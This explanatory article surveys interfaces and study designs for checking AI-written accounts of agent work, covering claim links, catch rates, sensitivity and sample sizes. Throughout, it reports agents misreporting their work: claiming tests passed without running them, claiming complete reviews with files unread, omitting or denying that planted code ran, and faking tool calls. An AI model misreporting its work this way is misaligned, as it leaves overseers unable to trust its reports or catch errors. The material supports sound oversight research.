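# Interface designs for checking and disputing AI accounts of what AI agents did

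## What is an AI account of agent activity, and why does it need checking?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening files, running commands, filling in web forms or sending messages, and chooses each action based on the result of the last. The person who set the task is usually doing something else in the meantime, so they learn about the work mostly from an account, a text or display in which an AI system describes what an agent did and why. Several interface designs aim to let people check and dispute these accounts, and each should be judged by whether it helps people catch more of the errors that matter.

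The record behind an account is whatever the software stored while the agent worked, such as actions, tool outputs, messages, files and screenshots. An interface may show part of the record as an ordered list of steps, called the trace. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for an agent that operates a web browser, has a typical trace. It includes a plan, a line of text for each action, a short summary for each group of actions, and screenshots that open with a click (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*).

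Agents can also direct other agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the agent talking with the user can start subagents, which work separately and return only a summary. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Create custom subagents*, subagents can start further subagents down to five levels, and only the top-level summary reaches the user. Claude Code keeps the full transcripts in separate files and by default deletes them after 30 days.

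Often the agent that did the work also writes the account. In other cases, an AI assistant reads the agents' records and explains them to a person. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes one such assistant. A coordinating model sends "scouts" through a large collection of traces, sends investigators to test the hypotheses the scouts bring back, and reports patterns of failure, including steps the agents should have taken but did not.

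Suppose a company tells a coordinating agent to cut its storage costs, and that agent divides the job among other agents. One of them deletes 400 folders "unused for 90 days", including one that held the only copy of the company's tax records. The finance manager receives an account that reads "removed 400 unused folders, saving 18%". This may all be true, since tax records can easily sit untouched for 90 days, but it doesn't mention that the tax records are gone.

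### Why people read the account instead of the record

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. The median session held 59 actions, and the median closing message made four claims. By the paper's count, the message referred to about one action in eleven. This low figure reflects the brevity of the messages more than neglect by the agent, because the method credits each claim with at most one action, so four claims can cover no more than 7% of 59 actions. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, messages left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the work. A message that mentions few of the agent's actions is therefore not a warning sign, since nearly all messages mention few.

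People can read the agent's trace instead of an AI account of it, but they find this difficult. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched twelve employees of a large technology firm run several Magentic-UI tasks at once. Nine complained that the text, screenshots and plans were wordy, repetitive or hard to connect to anything meaningful. One task asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. For six participants, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and used an estimate, and only three of them noticed. The sample is very small, but the participants were familiar with agents and had the trace on screen.

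Delegation adds to the difficulty, because an agent that passes on a result leaves out most of the decisions behind it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a chain in which agent A gives a task to B, and B gives part of it to C. A may have no way to monitor C and receives only B's summary of C's work, perhaps a single line with a quality score. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) includes the same gap in its definition of a delegated system, in which the top agent sees its sub-agents' outputs and combines them. Nothing in this arrangement requires B to check anything before passing it on. Anthropic has acknowledged that its model Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", as Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. In the storage case,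 only one layer separates the worker from the author of the account, but the account already omits the choice of 90 days as the cut-off and the choice to delete folders that the worker could have archived.

### Four ways an account fails

An account can misstate the record, as the storage account would if the worker had actually deleted 350 folders. It can leave out what matters, as the storage account does by not mentioning the tax records. It can repeat an error already in the record, which would happen if the file system had logged the wrong dates of last use. It can also give a plausible reason that was not the real one, which would happen if the worker had picked the largest folders and only afterwards described them as unused.

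Agents often misreport their work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from SWE-chat with the records behind them and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). Some claims are about work the agent never did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an agent that wrote "All tests pass" when it had searched through the test files but never run them. More often, the agent did real work but overstated the result. One agent in the study by Yang and colleagues merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared repository and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong place. Of 339 claims that agents took back after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

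Smyth and colleagues had twelve models review collections of files, each small enough to fit in the model's context window. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread, and in just over half of those incomplete runs it claimed to have done a complete review. The researchers had built harder collections because simpler ones did not reliably produce this behaviour, so the rates apply more to demanding reviews than to agent work in general. In a separate experiment, they required some agents to use subagents and barred others from using them. Delegation raised the share of complete reviews but did not make agents more honest about incomplete ones.

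A further 27.5% of the incomplete runs in the main test made no false claim but did not mention the gap. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) reports a clearer case of this failure, using module shadowing, in which a program loads a planted file in place of the genuine component of the same name. The program loaded the planted file in 62 runs. The agent's own output noted a risk at some point in 46 of those runs, but only 13 final reports mentioned the problem, and three of the 13 falsely denied that the planted code had run. Omissions are harder for a reader to catch than false statements because there is no claim to look up. Any account has to leave out nearly everything, so the fault lies in what was selected, and the reader must already have some idea of what is missing to spot it.

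A careful reader who checks an account against the record can be falsely reassured if the record itself is wrong. One participant in the Magentic-UI study read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, though the browser showed two. Such errors often start as an agent's own statement. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (2026), an agent reported seeing a reservation page that its browser had never displayed, then created real calendar entries from the imagined details. Agents on long jobs also run out of working memory and write handoff summaries to continue from. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) reports that two AI readers confirmed an unsupported restriction in 1.2 to 2.4% of such summaries, and an unsupported permission in 0.1 to 1.3%. These shares are small, but an agent that resumes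 from a summary has little reason to doubt it. Agents sometimes falsify records deliberately, too. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026 held clear evidence of faked tool calls.

An account can also give a reason that was not the real one. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) restates an old distinction from interpretability research between explanations that readers find plausible and explanations that are faithful to the process they explain. People also give reasons that were not the real ones. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who showed in 1977 that healthy people, when asked why they preferred one item to another,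 offered reasons that had played no part in the choice. An experimenter can test an AI system more directly by altering its stated reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *Project Ariadne* (2026) reports a run in which the researchers forced an agent to start from the premise that humans do not cause climate change. Its final answer was almost identical to the original, with a similarity score of 0.97, so the stated steps had evidently not produced it. This is one question with a well-known answer, and an agent choosing which folders to delete may depend more on its stated steps, but nobody could tell whether it does by reading them.

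In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, a paper on what language does when people delegate work, Lumbroso (2026) points out that two agents can both write "I resolved the merge conflict by keeping the newer version" when one is giving a true account and the other is seeking approval. He proposes asking for the condition under which the agent would have chosen differently. An answer such as "Because the older one still referenced the removed endpoint" gives another person something to test. A made-up condition can fail that test, though it can also pass by luck.

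Another AI can catch many misstatements. Yang and colleagues built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the record. Over 2,356 claims, it flagged 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. A weaker checker can be worse than none. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether logs supported 99 claims, it accepted 67% of them, while a human reader accepted 36%. Even the stronger detector trusts the record it receives and checks only the claims in the report, so it would not flag an account for leaving out the tax records. The finance manager might notice the omission, because she knows what was in the folder.

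### Grounded accounts and contestable accounts

An account is grounded when each of its claims points to the part of the record that supports it. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported a software fix as "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check that had examined the previous version. Linking the claim to that check would not have grounded it, because the check did not show that the new version was healthy. A fully grounded account may still omit the most important fact, since grounding applies only to the claims the account makes. It also inherits any errors in the record.

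An account is contestable when a reader can challenge it and the challenge can change the account or the outcome. Writers on automated decisions define the word both more narrowly and more broadly. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use it to mean giving people enough information to demand that a decision about them be revoked. Lumbroso calls a reason contestable when it comes with whatever would overturn it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) also requires a channel for the challenge, an impartial second look, and an explanation with a remedy. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates contesting a decision from seeking recourse, where the person accepts the decision as correct and wants to know how to get a different one. For accounts of agent work, the definition has to include some channel,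 because with information alone the finance manager would have a well-founded complaint but still lack the tax records.

An account can be grounded without being contestable, or contestable without being grounded. Suppose the storage account links "400 folders" to the deletion log and "18%" to the two storage bills, but appears on a read-only page after the system has permanently deleted the folders. The account is grounded, but the manager can't change it or recover a folder. Now suppose the account has no links, but the system keeps the folders for a month and a member of staff looks into every objection. The manager remembers where the tax records were, objects, and gets them back. That account is contestable, even though it gives her no evidence to inspect. Real exchanges come close to this second case. One agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14. It recounted,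 found ten, and corrected the file only because the user happened to notice the jump and asked how that could be.

### Six designs for checking and disputing

Designers have six main ways to help readers with these failures. Claim links connect each statement in an account to the entry in the raw record that supports it. Drill-down lets the reader move from a summary through more detailed levels to the raw record. Some assistants lay out the evidence about a result but withhold their verdict on whether it is right or wrong. Contrasting accounts come from two or more assistants that each try to describe the same activity accurately without seeing the others' work. An adversarial summary comes from an assistant told to make the strongest case that something went wrong. Challenge tools let the reader object to a particular claim, which can lead to a corrected account or a reversed action.

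## How can a study show that an interface improves human judgment?

To test whether any of the six designs works, researchers need agent results whose correctness they already know. They save a set of finished agent runs, some with right results and some with wrong ones, and ask people to accept or reject each result using either the new interface or a plain one, such as the bare trace. Both interfaces must be tested on the same runs, because an agent that repeats a task may make different mistakes, and people could then score better with one interface only because its runs were easier to judge.

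In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tested an interface that reopens the web pages an agent relied on, with the agent's search filters still in place. They chose eight stored runs, four with right answers and four with wrong ones. Each of the 14 participants alternated between the new interface and an ordinary one, and half started with the new one and half with the ordinary one, so every run appeared under both. No participant judged the same run twice. A very careful participant can't bias such a comparison much, because she judges as many runs with one interface as with the other.

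The wrong answers in that study were an agent's real mistakes. Researchers can also plant errors, which lets them control the number and kind. This method is older than AI agents. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which 203 peer reviewers of scientific work found about a third of ten major errors, and another in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. But planted errors may not resemble real ones. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which he had made by deleting information. He doesn't know how his mix of errors compares with the mix in real papers. A test of accounts of agent work that plants only false statements would not cover omissions, the kind of failure that led to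 the finance manager losing her tax records.

A reviewer can also reject a wrong result for a bad reason or by guessing. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants who rejected a solution had to point to the step that contained the mistake.

### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and sensitivity

The catch rate, H, is the share of wrong results that reviewers reject. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right results that they reject. A single accuracy figure mixes the two. Suppose reviewers judge 100 results, 20 of them wrong, once with interface A and once with interface B:

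| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (H) | 30% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 5% | 15% |
| Wrong results caught, of 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Right results accepted, of 80 | 76 | 68 |
| Overall accuracy | 82% | 82% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.12 | 1.56 |

Reviewers with B catch eight more errors than reviewers with the other interface, but they also raise eight more false alarms. These differences cancel out in the accuracy score. On accuracy alone, both interfaces seem nearly useless, because someone who accepted everything without looking would score 80%. But if a false alarm takes a few minutes to recheck and a missed error can cause a company to lose its tax records, B is far better.

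The last row comes from signal detection theory, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies to human oversight of AI systems. In this theory, every result leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong results arouse more suspicion on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the reviewer rejects whatever passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

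d' = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a rate to a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes about 0.52 and 15% becomes about −1.04. The d' for B is 0.52 + 1.04 = 1.56, and for A it is −0.52 + 1.64 = 1.12. A d' of zero means the reviewer rejects right and wrong results equally often.

The formula separates a change in how suspicious reviewers are from a change in how well they tell errors from sound work. Reviewers who only become more suspicious lower their threshold, which raises both H and F but leaves d' unchanged, while reviewers who can see the evidence better have a higher d'. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses language models as the overseers, makes the same distinction for long traces: a convincing trace might make errors harder to tell from sound work, or its many steps might make an overseer doubt everything. But d' can't replace the catch rate, because reviewers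 who catch 20% of errors with 1% false alarms have a d' of 1.48, higher than A's, yet would find only four of the 20 wrong results.

The pattern in the table also occurs in real data. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people judged answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an AI-written explanation that took a position on whether the answer was right. Their overall accuracy was 86%, 83% and 81%, differences that could be due to chance. But they accepted 72%, 65% and 87% of the answers. Together, these figures imply catch rates of roughly 74%, 81% and 40%, false-alarm rates of 9%, 16% and 2%, and d' values between 1.8 and 2.0. These estimates are rough because they come from group averages,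 but they suggest that the explanations had little effect on people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and made them much more willing to accept answers.

Overall accuracy also depends on how many results in the test are wrong. If only two of the 100 results were wrong, the same reviewers would score about 94% with A and 85% with B. The share of wrong results doesn't enter the calculation of H and F, but it may still affect them, because people who rarely see errors may check less carefully. A catch rate measured where half the results are wrong could therefore be higher than the rate in everyday work.

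### Over-reliance, time and confidence

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, more often than one would without its help. The comparison is needed because people also miss errors on their own. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measures over-reliance against people who work unaided. If reviewers with only the raw record caught 45% of the wrong results in the example above, they would find nine. With interface A they find six, so three of the errors they miss count as over-reliance. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting an AI's output when it is right, and it raises the false-alarm rate.

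*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used a looser definition, counting any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Another ten used a finer method, in which participants answered, saw the AI's advice, and answered again. Researchers can then count how often people who were right at first reject wrong advice, and how often people who were wrong at first switch to good advice. This works for short questions, but few people could give a first answer about whether an agent had sorted thousands of folders correctly. For agent work, a comparison group without the interface is therefore usually the only practical baseline.

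AI assistance can raise people's average accuracy without reliably helping on the questions the AI gets wrong, where people need the help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

A study should also report how long reviewers take. If each result took two minutes to review with A and three with B, 100 results would take 200 and 300 minutes. Reviewers would spend about 33 minutes for each error caught with A and about 21 with B, even though B is slower per result. Speed alone can mislead badly. In the study by Irons and colleagues, the group that caught the fewest errors was also the fastest, at 25 seconds per correct judgment compared with 46 for the group with the full article.

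Confidence is informative when researchers split it by whether the judgment was right. A person who is confident after missing an error will probably not look again, whereas high confidence in a correct rejection is harmless. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a redesigned trace, confidence rose most among participants who had just accepted a wrong answer.

### Why good ratings are weak evidence

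Many studies ask participants whether they liked an interface, understood the AI better or trusted it. These questions are easy to ask, and the answers matter for whether people will use the interface, but they are poor evidence that people catch errors.

Participants in the HANSEL study rated the new interface 4.0 out of 5 for helping them find problems in the agent's answer, against 2.6 for the ordinary one. But when the agent's answer was wrong, they submitted a correct one only slightly more often with the new interface (19 of 28 cases) than with the ordinary one (17 of 28). In the study by Irons and colleagues, people with AI explanations missed more than half of the errors, yet they reported the highest trust in the AI that had produced the answers (5.4 out of 7, against 4.1 and 4.3 for the other groups) and rated their supporting material the most useful.

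Fluent text may be enough to produce such ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts meant to explain an AI's predictions, and adding explanations written by a language model raised their sense of understanding and their trust. But people can feel they understand a chart and still be wrong about it. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites an experiment in which people preferred and trusted the interface that gave them worse results, and a comparison in which the perceived explainability of a system correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with accuracy. Trust is desirable only when the system deserves it, so a higher trust score can't count as a success until someone has checked how often the system was right.

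### Why a dozen participants are too few

A difference of 19 against 17 cases out of 28 would often occur by chance. So would the difference that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found, 37 correct judgments out of 48 against 35, and they acknowledge their study's low statistical power. Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

If 12 people each judge two wrong results with each interface, the study collects 24 judgments of wrong results per interface. If the true catch rate is 50% with both interfaces, chance will routinely produce differences of up to about 28 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a worthwhile improvement from 50% to 60%, researchers need about 390 judgments of wrong results per interface. That requires nearly 200 people if each judges two wrong results per interface, or about 40 if each judges ten.

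This calculation assumes, as a simplification, that every judgment is independent. Letting each person use both interfaces helps somewhat, because it removes differences between people from the comparison. Using only a few wrong results, as the HANSEL study did with four, makes the comparison less reliable, because the outcome may depend on whether those particular errors happen to suit the interface. Sensitivity is even less usable for individuals with so few wrong results, since a rate of 0% or 100% has no finite z value. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses the standard correction, which replaces a perfect score on n trials with (n − 0.5)/n. With two wrong results, a person who catches both gets a catch rate of 75% instead of 100%, so the correction strongly affects the score.

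Small studies are normal in this field. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a 2016 count in which the median user study at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, had 20 participants. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) reviewed 220 user studies of explainable AI and found that only 26 gave any reason for their sample size. Jain and colleagues ran a larger study, with about 72 raters per condition each judging about 36 sentences, and could detect a four-point gain in accuracy.

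Effects on time are often large enough for a small study to find. Zhang and colleagues measured 130 seconds per correctly completed task with their interface and 168 without it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. This is why so many papers report that a new interface made people faster with "no significant difference" in accuracy. In a study of a dozen people, accuracy could really have risen by 20 percentage points, or fallen, and the difference could still not be significant.

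### EduPanel, a planted-error study

Twelve people can produce a useful estimate if each judges many items. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) studied an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience from universities in Taiwan each scored 12 videos on ten qualities, for a total of 120 scores per expert.

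In the first round the experts worked without the AI. In the second they saw the AI's score and reasons for each item, rated their agreement on a five-point scale, and could revise their own score. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. After the researchers dropped cases where the experts' consensus was unclear or the video alone wasn't enough to judge, 26 planted errors remained, nine too generous and 17 too harsh. The researchers warned the experts in the instructions that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that some errors were deliberate.

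If disagreement means a mark of 1 or 2, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct scores. That gives a d' of about 1.13, almost the same as interface A's. The experts caught errors at a higher rate than A's reviewers because they had a lower threshold for disagreeing. They caught 51% of the overly generous scores and 40% of the overly harsh ones. The size of an error mattered more than its direction, as they caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. The researchers also report a measure that doesn't depend on which marks count as disagreement. A randomly chosen planted error has a lower agreement mark than a randomly chosen correct score 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

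The experts revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was planted and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a bad output without changing their own rating. The experts' earlier scores may partly explain this, since someone who rejects a planted score has good reason to keep their own if it is sound. A person who reads an account of an agent's work usually has no earlier answer to fall back on. If the finance manager doubts the claim about unused folders but does nothing, the files will not be recovered. A study of accounts therefore needs to record both whether reviewers notice a problem and what they do next.

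The AI did seem to help where the researchers had not altered its scores. The experts' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. In one video, the narrator put DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts let this pass in the first round, but the AI flagged it. However, a single researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, and the gain shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points when measured against references made without the AI. No group scored the videos a second time without AI, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look. Nobody saw the planted errors through a different interface, so the 44% figure can't show that this design is better than another.

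### Comparing people, AI and the two together

A study that compares only two interfaces can't show whether an AI checker working alone would do better than people using either one. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares people using AI with people alone and AI alone, across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people using AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Showing an explanation or a confidence level made no significant difference.

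The average combines opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment included in the analysis, the AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. With bird photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together scored 90%. This is probably because people who know a subject also know when to overrule the AI.

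Most of those experiments used older, non-generative AI. The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers only generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35, from the 171 effect sizes that included AI alone). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but the researchers treat that as a hypothesis to test because studies with explanations may differ in other ways too. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, a common sign that small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

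Neither synthesis measures catch rates, and both pool speed, accuracy and quality into one scale. Their main lesson for accounts of agent work is that studies should compare reviewers using an interface with a detector working alone, like the one Yang and colleagues built. The interface has to add something to what the detector can do, for instance by helping people notice omissions.

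## Does linking each claim to the raw record help people catch errors?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often include links in their answers, usually to web pages. Claim links lead to the agent's own record instead, so the finance manager could click on "saving 18%" and see the storage bills behind the figure. Whether she then catches more errors depends on where the link leads and what she does after following it.

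### How a claim link works

The system in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) first divides the record into units, each with an identifier, its original text and its location in the source. Each paragraph of an agent's reply is one unit, and so is each tool call together with its result. Ordinary code does this without a language model, so the same record always produces the same units. Eight AI models searched agents' work for decisions worth checking, and they generally located the evidence better with this structure than with the raw material, though human reviewers may respond differently.

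The system splits the account into claims. "Removed 400 unused folders, saving 18%" contains three: the agent removed 400 folders, nobody was using them, and the bill fell by 18%. The system then attaches the addresses of the supporting evidence to each claim, and the interface shows that evidence when the reader hovers over or clicks the claim.

Many claims rest on calculations, which are harder to link because no single entry contains the answer. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot that links such claims to the calculations behind them, using data on visits to a shopping website. Suppose a product manager asks where foreign shoppers on phones run into trouble, and the answer is that 31.3% of South African mobile users leave between putting an item in the cart and starting to check out. This could mean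 31.3% of all these users or of those who had put something in the cart. Google's Gemini, given the same question, showed the Python code it had run, which is little help to a manager who doesn't program.

In the design by Law and colleagues, the agent analyses data by calling tools, which write their steps and results into the cells of a reference table. In this example, one cell holds the two filters (mobile devices, South Africa) and the percentage of users who reached each stage of a purchase. Each percentage has its own address. When the agent writes its answer, it wraps each claim in a citation tag that contains one or more addresses and can include arithmetic. The tag around 31.3% contains the address of the 67.3% who added an item to the cart, a minus sign, and the address of the 36% who reached the checkout. Hovering over the figure opens a panel with the filters, the stages and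 the subtraction. The manager can now see that 31.3% is a share of all South African mobile users. Among those who had put something in the cart, about 47% (31.3 ÷ 67.3) left before the checkout, which makes the problem look much worse.

### Links made during the work and links added afterwards

The 67.3% in that panel comes straight from the tool that computed it. The agent still writes the sentence and chooses the addresses, so it can describe the right number wrongly or point to the wrong cell. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) describes an earlier method that removes part of that risk. The model writes the address of a data field where the number should go, and software fills in the value. The printed number always matches the field, but the model can still pick the wrong field.

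Other systems write the answer first and look for support afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful if the answer depended on the passage. A model can state a fact it learned in training and then cite any document that agrees. The finance manager can still use such a link to confirm a fact, but it can mislead her about the agent's reasons. If the agent picked the largest folders and later cited their dates of last use as the reason, every link would be correct but the stated reason would be false.

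Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how firmly citations are tied to their sources. A model answered questions from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four words of its answer into a passage it hadn't cited and asked again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. When they added four words to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available.

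On three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, the citation followed the copied words in 9 to 15% of cases, and on a set based on web pages in 3%. Without the copied words, the model did not cite these passages for the same claims. Three versions of the model with extra training to answer correctly did no better. All four models are small, with 7 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for the much larger models behind today's agents. The test measures how easily copied words move a citation, which only indirectly indicates how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. Measuring unfaithfulness directly requires looking inside the model, which *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) attempts by altering the activity of internal components to find which ones affect the citations.

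Links can also become inaccurate after the agent makes them, if a source changes or a claim from one run ends up next to the log of another. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing a receipt with each claim. The receipt contains the claim's exact position in the answer, the supporting passage, the version of the source and the steps that led to the answer, all tied together by a hash, a short code that changes if any of them change. Verification caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap one part for another, and creating and checking a receipt took about two milliseconds. With an ordinary citation and a separate log, the same kind of check caught only 18% of claims moved from elsewhere. But an intact receipt doesn't mean that the passage supports the claim. The researchers wrote 16 claims to fool a simple test of support based on shared words, and all 16 passed.

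### Link precision, link recall and coverage

Link precision is the share of links that lead to a passage supporting the claim. Link recall is the share of the account's claims that have such a link. Coverage is the share of the important events in the record that the account mentions.

Suppose the finance manager receives a longer account with ten claims. Nine have links, and eight of those links are sound. The other, on "saving 18%", opens a bill from the wrong year. Link precision is 8/9, or 89%, and link recall is 8/10, or 80%. Three events in the record matter to her: the agent deleted 400 folders, chose 90 days as the cut-off, and deleted the only copy of the tax records. The account mentions only the first, so coverage is 1/3, or 33%. If all ten claims are true, the company could raise precision and recall to 100% by fixing the bad link and adding the missing one, but coverage would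 still be 33%.

If one claim in ten is false, recall can't exceed 90%, because a false claim can't have a sound link. The scores also depend on how strictly someone judges support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, scores an uncited factual claim as zero for recall and ignores sentences that only introduce or summarise. For precision, it counts a passage as relevant if it supports some of the claim's key points. A deletion log would therefore count as relevant to "removed 400 unused folders" even if it didn't show whether the folders were unused. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) proposes that interfaces show readers how a passage relates to a claim, not only whether the passage supports it.

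Agents that write reports from web research have often scored poorly on precision. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that their links consistently worked and led to relevant pages. However, their claims were often inaccurate, and more so when the models searched more. A reader who checks only that a page opens and covers the right subject would miss these errors.

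The same number may appear in many places in an agent's files, so a link to a matching number may not support the claim. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied research papers by AI agents and the agents' experiment files, and labelled 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the numbers without proper support did appear in the agent's files, but they belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A checker that only looks for the number somewhere in the files would accept 87 to 95% of these misattributed numbers. In one paper, the value 0.1000 matched 24 entries, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

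The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the number in the paper, and scores each entry by how many words it shares with the text around that number. It then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, such as 0.4573 in place of 0.4583, and certifies the claim only if the real number scores well and higher than all ten. Human readers could trace 78 of the 85 certified claims (92%) to the right source. But the checker certified only about 23% of all claims, and most of the rest were sound too (57% in one sample and 72% in another), so the lack of a certificate is a poor reason to reject a claim. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, confirmed more of the sound claims than the checker did but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

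### Why links can't reveal an omission

Links from claims to the raw record don't point readers to omissions, because a fact the account leaves out has no claim to link from. AI checkers also struggle with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight designs for AI judges of clinical notes. The judges scored 79 to 94% at telling a flawed note from a clean version when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 50 to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would score 50%. Even the best design reached only 68% when the missing fact was critical.

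An account can make some omissions checkable by including negative claims, such as "no deleted folder held the only copy of a file". A single entry in the record can't support a claim like this. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), software looks at the cited entries to check whether an agent used a tool, but searches every recorded tool call to check whether the agent never used it. A company could require each account of a deletion job to include answers to a fixed list of questions, such as whether any deleted folder held the only copy of a file. The finance manager would then have a claim about those files to check, though someone would still have to think of the right questions beforehand.

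Even a full search covers only what the record contains. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a log that has a valid digital signature and lists three external emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows that four left the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual channel, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Every link into the log would work, and only a comparison with the gateway shows that the log is missing an email.

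### What happened when people used links

Law and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 90 people whose jobs involve data analysis. Participants rated ten statements about the shopping data from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third of them saw the statements alone, a third also saw the Python code and its output, and a third saw a panel with the linked evidence. The panel was already open, so participants didn't have to look for the evidence.

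The first experiment can't show whether links help people catch errors, because every statement in it was correct. The average rating was 0.93 for the statements alone, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with links. This shows that links make people believe a claim more, though a panel of impressive but irrelevant figures might have had the same effect.

In the second experiment, four of the ten statements were wrong. Two misreported a correct result, for example by writing "over 2,000 times" when the data showed 1,844. In the other two, the calculation had left out a filter, so a figure for shoppers of all ages appeared as the figure for those aged 45 to 70. New participants gave these average ratings:

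| | Statements alone | Code and output | Links, with errors in red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Four wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |
| Difference | −0.52 | 2.37 | 4.96 |

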